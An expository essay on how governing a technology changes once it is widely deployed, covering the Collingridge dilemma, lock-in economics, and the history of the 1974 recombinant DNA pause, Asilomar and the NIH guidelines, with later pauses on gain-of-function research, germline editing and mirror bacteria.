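# Governing a technology in wide use compared with one still in the laboratory

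## What changes when a technology leaves the laboratory

Technology governance means deciding how people may build, sell and use a technology, and making sure they follow those decisions. Governments do this through laws and agencies. Scientists, companies and professional bodies also do it, sometimes years before any law exists. Cars, nuclear power stations, gene splicing and artificial intelligence (AI) have all been governed in some form.

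Researchers worried about a technology might agree to pause their experiments, and a regulator might require a licence or order a product off the shelves. The right choice depends heavily on how far the technology has already spread. Fifty laboratories that read the same journals can agree to stop an experiment, but no such agreement is possible among fifty million owners of a product, most of whom would never hear of the proposal. The dividing line is deployment, the point from which people outside the developing organisation use a technology, by sale, release or service. Before deployment, the developers are nearly the only people whose conduct has to change.

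### The Collingridge dilemma

The British historian of science David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the account starts from the premise that people can avoid harm from a technology only if they know that it does or will do harm and are able to change it. Collingridge thought that these conditions seldom hold at the same time: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Nordmann, 2010, *A forensics of wishing*). By the time the need is obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy that change is slow and expensive.

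In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design or use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Seventy years later the harms were well known, but changing the car meant changing much else.

Knowledge of a technology and power over it need separate treatment, because they do not always move in opposite directions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues this from forty years of environmental regulation. Regulators can understand the risks of a new technology when the harm works through a familiar mechanism. A new factory process, for example, still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists already know how smoke and waste travel. The article also counts civil nuclear power as a success of risk management, although Collingridge saw it as the clearest case of his dilemma. Engineers could not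 calculate every path to an accident, but there were few plants, technically competent organisations ran them, and designers could add layers of backup. Control has been less successful where the harm depends on how people respond to an invention, or where the invention is a broad and loosely defined capability. Generative AI partly fits both descriptions, and according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

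### How a technology becomes entrenched

A technology is entrenched when people use it so widely, have invested so much in it or have copied it so often that changing or removing it is difficult or expensive. These causes tend to add to one another.

The simplest obstacle to changing a technology in wide use is money already spent. Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that a firm will keep running an obsolete machine as long as running it costs less than buying and operating a new one, because the money spent on the old machine is gone either way. On its own this is a mild obstacle, since the machine will wear out and a regulator can wait until it does.

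It is harder to wait for users to give up a technology once they have rearranged their habits and skills around it. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) lists, among the reasons governments fall behind, how quickly people absorb new tools and then expect better ones. Demand can also grow to match supply. Collingridge described energy planners who built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful electricity, and the forecasts came true.

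A technology in wide use also acquires shared standards, which can outlast the equipment first built to them. George Stephenson built early British railways with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he knew that width from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have mostly favoured a broader gauge, and none of the original track survives, yet over half the world's railway routes use his. The gauge persists because new wheels have to fit the old track, new track has to fit the old wheels, and railway operators want to run trains onto neighbouring lines.

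Some technologies also consist largely of information, which nobody can recall once it is public. A car maker can trace its cars and repair them, but someone who publishes a method cannot trace and correct every copy. Neither can a company that releases an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. A single release may make such a technology as hard to withdraw as the railways became over decades.

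Finally, some people earn their living from a deployed technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread thinly. The beneficiaries therefore have the stronger reason to lobby. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) adds Collingridge's observation that once rival firms or countries all expect the same future, they race to perfect one design and stop looking at alternatives.

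### Why an early lead can be unbeatable

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a poor design can win even if nobody lobbies and every buyer chooses sensibly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies competing to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time, take whichever option is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Arthur's key assumption is increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

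Suppose half the buyers lean towards technology A and half towards B. With Puffert's numbers, a buyer who leans towards A gets 10 from A and 8 from B when nobody yet owns either, and a buyer who leans towards B gets the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value to everyone by 1. If A gets more than 20 adoptions ahead, even buyers who lean towards B get more from A, so every later buyer chooses it. Eventually one technology gets that far ahead, and the order in which buyers arrive determines which one.

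Neither technology is better overall in that version. In a 1989 variant, Arthur gave all buyers the same tastes and made B the better design in the long run.

| Earlier adoptions of that design | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first buyer compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The eleventh compares 11 with 4, because B still has no owners. After ninety buyers have chosen A, the next compares 19 with 4, although a buyer who followed ninety adopters of B would have received 31. If the values rise evenly between the columns, a hundred buyers of A receive a total of 1,495, and a hundred buyers of B would have received 1,885.

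Suppose, using the same numbers, that a government pays each buyer of B the difference until B can compete unaided. If it starts before anyone has bought A, it must subsidise 20 buyers at a total cost of 63. If it starts after 90 people have bought A, it must subsidise 50 buyers at a cost of about 380, six times as much. If it spends less than it needs to, the next unsubsidised buyer goes back to A. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies do not revive the excluded technology, and that large ones drive out the dominant one.

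Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), dispute how often markets get stuck with an inferior technology. They argue that the owner of a better one can foresee the profit, sell below cost at first and raise the price later. They also challenge the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster, but the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most, so QWERTY may be a poor example of lock-in.

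The general objection is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a supplier knows early on that B will turn out better. Puffert replies that people usually do not know this about new, unproven products. The economist Paul David had already remarked that a market can settle before anyone has learned what the alternatives are worth, which is an economic version of Collingridge's dilemma. The objection also assumes that the supplier can collect the gains. If B is better because it spares bystanders some harm, its buyers will not pay extra for that, so its owner cannot profit from that advantage.

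### Keeping mistakes cheap

Collingridge wanted ways to govern technology in spite of his dilemma. Stilgoe (2015) remarks in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* that people remember the dilemma and forget this aim. Collingridge did not trust better forecasts to solve the problem. Because mistakes were bound to happen, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo at little expense, a quality he called corrigibility.

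Genus and Stirling list long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs that a technology will be hard to change once it is in use. Collingridge found these traits in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A country that builds many small power plants can change course more easily than one that builds a few giant ones, though it gives up some economies of scale.

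van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, observes that most later approaches went the other way and tried to improve prediction. He prefers Collingridge's route: introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects and adjust. Prediction, he warns, also pulls attention towards thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as tiny robots that replicate until they have consumed the planet.

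Croy has a good objection to corrigibility. Staying flexible costs money, and early on nobody can say how much to spend. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have priced the equipment to monitor it. Sometimes speed also matters more than flexibility, as in the search for an AIDS cure. Croy would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development. But it is often possible to rank options roughly by how much they would cost to reverse without forecasting their effects. Withdrawing a product from a thousand trial users costs less than withdrawing it from a whole country, whatever the product turns out to do.

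### Who gets to say that it is too early

Several critics regard claims that it is "too early" or "too late" to regulate a technology as tactics in a dispute over power, not neutral judgments about timing. In its campaign briefing *Bad Timing*, ETC Group complains that opponents of technology assessment always say the timing is wrong. At first they say the science is too immature to regulate, yet companies often deploy technologies before the science matures. The chemical and energy industries, for example, spent billions on plants that relied on catalysts decades before anyone understood how the catalysts worked. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to the US government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", more than two years after ChatGPT's public release.

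The dilemma itself can become an excuse for not involving users early. *Moral dilemmas of animal production systems* describes experts who say they would gladly involve future users early on, but who give them too little concrete information to picture the product in their lives. Selin (2006) argues that people assign timing to a technology and that it is not a property of the technology itself. Genus and Stirling conclude that responsible innovation is often a struggle against those who already hold power, and that accountability to the public matters more than finding the right method.

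Nordmann objects that the search for a "right moment" assumes that people in the present can know remote outcomes well enough to steer them, which he considers a conceit. Societies can instead try something, watch the results and adjust. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and who holds power.

These criticisms weaken the dilemma as a guide to when to act, and they give reason to ask who benefits from delay when someone says it is too soon. They do less to weaken the claim that changing a technology becomes more expensive as its use spreads. Eguiluz and colleagues also stress that the dilemma arises from human decisions and institutions, so different decisions can make it less severe.

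### The tools

Seven tools cover most of what people have tried. Each relies on conditions that deployment can take away.

| Tool | What it is | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | An agreed or ordered halt to a defined activity, for a set time or until people meet a condition | A group small enough to persuade, or a law that reaches all of them |
| Norm | A shared expectation of conduct that peers, funders or reputation enforce, rather than law | People who can see a breach and who care about it |
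| Licence | Permission that someone must hold before making, selling or operating something, and that an authority can take away | Makers, sellers or owners whom the authority can find |
| Design rule | A requirement on how a product works, as opposed to who may have it | A maker who still controls the design |
| Withdrawal | Taking a product already in use off the market or out of service | Copies that someone can locate or switch off |
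| Input control | A restriction on something that builders need, such as money, materials, chips or electricity | A scarce input with few suppliers |
| Liability | A legal duty to pay for harm that one's product or conduct causes | A victim who can prove the cause and a defendant who can pay |

Either developers or governments can make the rules for a technology. Self-governance means rules that developers set for themselves without a legal requirement. Government rules bind people who never agreed to them, and a court or agency can punish a breach. Many of the same tools are available under both. Scientists can agree to a moratorium or a legislature can order one, and a company can withdraw a product voluntarily or because a regulator insists. Self-governance can begin as soon as developers agree, so it suits the years before deployment, but a developer can abandon its commitments once they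 become expensive to keep.

### Four technologies, early and late

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. Researchers first made it in 1972 and called for a halt to some experiments in 1974. The halt held until safety rules replaced it. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, did not go on sale until 1982.

Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. By 1978 the US government was using secrecy orders to hold back work on encryption, but the orders had little lasting success because the central idea was already in print.

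Small camera drones became available to ordinary buyers in about 2010. The US aviation regulator began requiring owners to register them in December 2015, when people already owned a great many.

Social media platforms use recommendation software to choose which posts or videos each person sees. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006, and some platforms later adjusted their systems, but it was 2022 before the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of such software.

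## Pausing research before there is a product: recombinant DNA to 1975

Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four technologies whose developers paused research before anyone outside their laboratories was using it. The pause lasted seven months and grew out of a graduate student's project that she never finished.

### How gene splicing works

DNA is the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary information, and a gene is a stretch of it that usually contains the instructions for making one protein. To splice genes, researchers cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria make to cut up the DNA of invading viruses. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one of these enzymes, EcoRI, which leaves a short loose strand at each cut end. Any two pieces of DNA cut by EcoRI will stick together, whichever species they came from, and a second enzyme seals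 the join.

To clone a gene, researchers usually splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its main chromosome, and then get bacteria to take up the plasmid. Each time a bacterium divides, it copies the plasmid, including the foreign gene, so one cell grows into a colony with millions of copies of the gene.

The bacterium was nearly always *Escherichia coli*, which is easy to grow but also lives in the human gut. Most biologists believed that the laboratory strain, K12, could no longer survive outside a laboratory. Microbiologists feared that an altered K12 might encounter related bacteria in someone's intestines, as Peterson (2010) explains in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. Many of the gene splicers had trained as biochemists and had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves.

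### The experiment that Janet Mertz gave up

In December 1970 Janet Mertz joined the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, which studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), she planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli* to grow them in quantity and study how they cause cancer. She described the plan in June 1971 on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, wanted her to stop at once, and on 28 June he telephoned Berg to object to putting the genes of a possible cancer virus into a bacterium that lives in people.

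Nobody knew whether SV40 could harm humans. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that contaminated polio vaccine had already exposed several million people to it, with no apparent effect on cancer rates. Berg at first saw no real danger, but after asking colleagues and finding some of them uneasy, he decided late in 1971 that his laboratory would not put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. By then his colleague David Jackson had already joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, work the group published in 1972. When Mertz found a much easier way to make such hybrids that year, she sterilised them instead of trying them in bacteria because she had come to think that society rather than scientists should decide whether such research was worth doing.

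Stopping at this stage meant that one laboratory gave up one line of work and Mertz lost the chance to be the first person to clone a gene. The worry about escape was reasonable. When Berg's staff took blood tests in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, so the virus had already passed from the bench into the people working there.

### The Berg letter

One laboratory's restraint did not stop others from going ahead. In March 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, spliced two plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics and grew the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work that June at a small specialist conference, whose participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. Over the summer John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined Boyer and Cohen to clone a frog gene. Morrow, who had watched Mertz abandon her project,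 chose frog DNA because it was unlikely to alarm anyone. By October the three had shown that bacteria would copy an animal gene and make RNA from it.

Other laboratories now wanted Cohen's plasmid. Time's *DOOMSDAY* recounts that some of them intended to use it for the very tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, which shocked him. Berg, by now chairman of the Academy's committee, met six colleagues in April 1974, and they decided to ask everyone to wait. Their letter appeared on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

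- **Type 1:** making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria an antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. This type also included plasmids that combined resistances to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining any DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to self-copying DNA such as plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

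"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked researchers to weigh carefully, but not to defer, experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, since animal cells might contain hidden viral sequences. Under that request, Morrow's frog experiment could have gone ahead, but Mertz's would have been deferred.

The deferral was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on a judgment of potential risk, because there was hardly any data.

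The printers dropped a word from the version in *Nature*, which led the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson to conclude that the Americans wanted to ban research he had been doing for years. He complained to the journal and remained a critic throughout.

### Asilomar: from a halt to a scale of precautions

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Working groups brought proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, but disagreed about how strict to be. Most of the virus group wanted to resume research under existing cancer-laboratory rules. Only Andrew Lewis dissented, insisting on waiting for safer materials. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner then won support for what he called biological containment, which meant working only with bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they would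 die if they escaped. The virus group accepted the idea the next day.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court if an experiment injured someone, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up making the rules. Fredrickson, who later ran the NIH, thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. At noon on 27 February the participants approved it, with four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voting against it.

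The central rule of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Level | Examples of the work | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from microbes that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
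| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that do not normally swap genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | Genes of animal viruses; DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, filters, lower air pressure inside than outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Work that could create a severe disease or ecological hazard | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |
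| Still deferred | DNA from highly dangerous germs; toxin genes; cultures of more than 10 litres that could make something harmful | None good enough yet |

The experiment that Mertz gave up falls in the moderate row. After Asilomar, a researcher could do it in a suitable room with a bacterium shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. The organisers wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and expected to revise the levels as evidence came in. They also listed open questions, including how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that the weakened strains turned out to be hardier than their makers believed.

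### Why researchers kept to it

The organisers had been unsure whether anyone would comply with the pause. Many scientists protested, but everyone seems to have observed it, according to both Grace and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause was easier to arrange because there were so few people to persuade. Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, notes that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do this research in 1975. Newcomers often had to ask Cohen for a plasmid or Boyer for an enzyme, and both men had signed the letter. The people with the most to lose from the pause were among those who had proposed it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, went further than most, pledging in a 16-page memorandum to colleagues that he would stop his own Type 1 experiments.

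The NIH was the field's main funder, and the signatories had publicly asked its director to act, so a researcher who ignored them had reason to worry about the next grant. That worry proved justified when the NIH's new advisory committee met the day after Asilomar and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

News of the pause spread widely because *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* all printed the letter. The need to publish in journals may also have made it pointless to break the pause secretly. Fredrickson explains that a scientist gets credit for a discovery only by publishing the evidence so that others can check it. Anyone who secretly ran a deferred experiment would have had to disclose it to gain anything from it.

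The request was also small, since most gene splicing could continue and scientists knew that a meeting early in the new year would reconsider the rest. The pause would probably not have lasted much longer without that meeting. By the second day of the meeting, at Asilomar, Watson was already demanding an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed since he signed the request.

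### Who was invited, and what they could discuss

Berg chose the final guest list himself and invited molecular biologists. The French participant Philippe Kourilsky regretted the absence of ecologists. When Anderson asked the members of the plasmid group how many of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, they admitted they had little experience. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. Science for the People, an activist group to which Signer belonged, sent an open letter calling for the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

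The strongest argument for a wider group is that people outside the research could bear the risk. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale had suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work led to control of cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the research and would get none of the fame.

David Baltimore, who opened the 1975 meeting, told participants to leave aside two subjects, the genetic alteration of humans and the military use of gene splicing. Commerce was not on the agenda either, although Stanford was already seeking a patent on the cloning method. Cohen had disclosed the method to the university's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared, and Stanford applied for the patent in November. Berg knew about the application and feared that publicity would derail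 the safety talks, but most participants did not know about it. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first cloning paper, said that he asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar and that Cohen refused to discuss it. Cohen had insisted that he would gain nothing personally. Still, the patent would be worth little unless gene splicing resumed, so some of the people deciding whether to end the pause had ties to an institution that stood to profit if it ended.

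Defenders reply that the meeting worked because its agenda was narrow. The critics Blue and Hogan (2024) report in *Getting democracy wrong* that Berg himself credited its success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a remarkable success. They accept that the fears now look greatly overstated, but point out that the rules loosened as evidence accumulated and that the research led to insulin, vaccines and crops.

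Both sides have a point. Three and a half days were barely enough to agree on containment levels, and a debate about eugenics or patents would probably have ended without any rules. But postponing those questions works only if someone takes them up later, and by then the patent was in place. The safe outcome also does not show that the precautions prevented a disaster, since Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent. The episode is therefore good evidence that a pause can hold, but it is of little use for judging how much protection a pause gives.

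Some of the original organisers came to doubt that the method would work in other cases. Blue and Hogan report that participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000 agreed that it no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves.

### Three later attempts

Gain-of-function experiments give a germ a new or stronger ability, sometimes to find out which natural mutations to watch for. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread through the air among mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals individually. As in 1975, a review process replaced a halt, but this halt lasted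 more than three years instead of seven months.

In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review high-risk pathogen projects again, and in July 2026 the White House issued a permanent replacement, the *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The Chinese-language report *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Causing Controversy* (Huxiu, 2026) describes its terms. The government will not fund seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. An independent board now reviews anything that might qualify, instead of the funding agency. Scientists who break the rules can lose their federal money and access to new life-science grants for five years.

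The policy has caused trouble because it applies to all pathogens instead of a fixed list. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording could prove too loose or too tight in practice. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports experts' fears that the limits will leave the country less ready for new outbreaks. Agencies had 120 days, until late November 2026, to publish detailed guidance. The policy will not cover privately funded work unless Congress passes a law.

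A change to the DNA of a human egg, sperm or early embryo can pass to every later generation. By 2015 a new tool, CRISPR-Cas9, had made such changes cheap and fairly precise, and two groups of scientists called for a halt to their use in patients. Berg and Baltimore were again among the leaders. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argued that they had copied a method from Asilomar that could not work here. That method was to contain the altered organisms, then study them in containment to find out whether they were dangerous. Edited embryos can be contained simply by not starting a pregnancy, and researchers can then check whether the tool cuts in the wrong place. But they cannot learn how an edit affects a person over a lifetime unless a person lives with it, which the halt forbids.

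Guttinger asks for more certainty than medicine usually gets, since the first patients in any trial also take a risk that animal tests could not rule out. But he is right that research done during this halt cannot provide the proof of safety needed to end it. Someone eventually has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the 2015 proposals left open who would decide.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. The call for restraint was not binding on him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison only after the children were born. Many countries now forbid the practice, but no worldwide treaty does, and some places have not settled the question. In November 2026 Wits University described a national dialogue in South Africa about whether the country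 should ever allow it.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build one, warned that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought building one was probably at least ten years away, and they did not oppose work on mirror-image drug molecules, which cannot reproduce.

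This halt has come at a much earlier stage than the one in 1974, which followed the first cloned genes. People are being asked to give up an organism that nobody has yet, and they can continue the most useful part of the research. The July 2026 policy also barred US federal funding for the work. According to Huxiu, no government had made the work illegal by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

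### What a research pause has to specify

| Pause | Scope | Duration | Exit condition | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two defined types of experiment | Seven months | Better evidence on hazards, or a way to stop spread | Peers, backed by the main funder |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | Work likely to strengthen three kinds of virus | Just over three years | A new federal review policy | US agencies, over their own grantees |
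| Germline editing, 2015 | Use in patients | Open | Understanding of safety, if that is possible | National law, where it exists |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Building a whole organism | Open | Strong evidence of safety | Funders |

The scope of a pause should be worded so that researchers can tell whether tomorrow's experiment is covered. The 1974 definitions mostly made this clear because they described which DNA would be joined to which. Words like "dangerous" and "high-risk" do not make it clear, since they describe a result that the experiment may be meant to discover. A narrow scope also gives most people no reason to resist, but the drafters then have to check that nobody can create the same hazard through permitted experiments.

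The pause should end on a set date unless somebody renews it, and that date should be close enough for a competitive scientist to tolerate the wait. A pause meant to be permanent is a ban and needs a different justification. It probably also needs a law, because peers would likely lose patience with policing one another for decades.

The organisers of a pause should say what evidence would end it, check that permitted research can produce that evidence, and say who will judge it. If permitted research cannot produce it, they should say at the start that the decision will be about acceptable risk. The people who would bear that risk then have a strong claim to take part in the decision.

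Whoever enforces a pause has to reach everyone able to do the experiment, including those who expect to be able to do it before the pause ends. Scientific peers could manage that in 1974. A funder reaches only the people it pays. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies the same gap in federal checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months had no funder behind it. When a technique is getting cheaper, the organisers of a voluntary pause should start asking for legislation on the day they announce it, because the first person to ignore the pause may be someone they don't know.

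## Extending laboratory rules to companies: recombinant DNA after 1975

When the Asilomar conference ended in February 1975, most people who spliced genes had public funding. In April 1976 Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene cloning, co-founded Genentech to make medicines with it. Two months later the US government published its safety rules as a condition of research grants, so they did not bind companies without those grants.

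### The 1976 guidelines

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent 1975 turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules. In December its chairman told the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, that the rules were finished, but Fredrickson wanted to hold a public hearing before issuing them. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he saw openness as the only way to lower the tension. He held the hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on 23 June.

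The NIH guidelines kept both of Asilomar's safeguards, secure laboratories and weakened organisms. The NIH graded laboratories from P1, for work with harmless organisms, to P4, which resembled the conference's high level of containment. For biological containment, the NIH's director had to certify each new plasmid before anyone used it, and by January 1977 he had certified only two for work with mammalian genes. Cloning the insulin gene from human cells required a P4 laboratory.

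The scientist in charge of a project had to report safety problems to the NIH and to a biosafety committee at their institution. But most decisions stayed with the NIH, because scientists did not want local committees second-guessing their experiments. They came to regret this, because every change to a project then needed permission from an NIH office that called itself "desperately understaffed". The drafters had also left out any procedure for revising the rules. Fredrickson recalls that the guidelines were practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced quickly.

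Other federal agencies agreed in the autumn of 1976 to apply the guidelines to research that they funded. Privately funded work remained outside.

### Why Congress never covered companies

A committee of federal agencies advised in 1977 that only a new law could extend the guidelines to all research in the country. Members of Congress had already begun writing one, and introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, recalls that in March 1977 people assumed a law would pass and were arguing about what it would say.

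Members of Congress did not disagree much about safety standards. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a briefing on the 1978 House bill for the subcommittee that handled it, Burke Zimmerman said everyone accepted that the NIH's standards would apply. The 1977 bills stalled because they contained so much administrative detail that members kept proposing amendments to it. The most heated dispute was over whether federal law should override stricter local rules. University administrations lobbied for the override, and environmental groups lobbied against it.

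The 1978 House bill attempted much less. It would have required everyone, including companies, to follow the NIH's containment rules for two years. The health department could have inspected laboratories, fined violators $5,000 or asked a court to stop them. Fredrickson endorsed the bill. Committees in both chambers approved legislation, but none of it reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to notify the government of their work also failed.

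Cook-Deegan gives several reasons for the loss of momentum. Biologists found that bacteria of different species already exchange genes in nature, which made gene splicing look less novel. The first useful cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, also lobbied hard. A simple bill might well have passed in early 1977, but sponsors produced one only after the fear had begun to fade.

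### The race for insulin

Several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, as a step towards bacteria that could make the hormone for people with diabetes. One was at the University of California, San Francisco, where Axel Ullrich was working on the rat version. The best tool was a new plasmid, pBR322, from Boyer's laboratory at the same university. In mid-January 1977 the NIH's committee provisionally approved pBR322 but wanted more data. Boyer telephoned the news to his laboratory, someone there passed it on, and Ullrich started work. He had not understood that the committee's approval was different from certification by the NIH director, which came only on 7 July.

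The group learned of the mistake on 4 February. It made no new clones but kept growing and testing those it had, and in early March Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the gene. His department head, William Rutter, told an NIH deputy director informally by telephone, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. On 23 May, Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman announced the result without mentioning the first attempt, which a reporter for *Science* exposed in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so fast when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

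The university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action. Years later, when the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over the insulin patent, the trial judge gave a much harsher account, finding that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and that their published data came from the forbidden plasmid. The paper described four pieces of insulin DNA, and an expert witness matched them to pieces from the pBR322 experiments. Ullrich himself agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be due to chance.

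The judge also found that Goodman had contacted Lilly and Genentech within days of learning that the clone was real. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." These are one judge's findings, and the university appealed, leading to the Federal Circuit's 1997 ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*.

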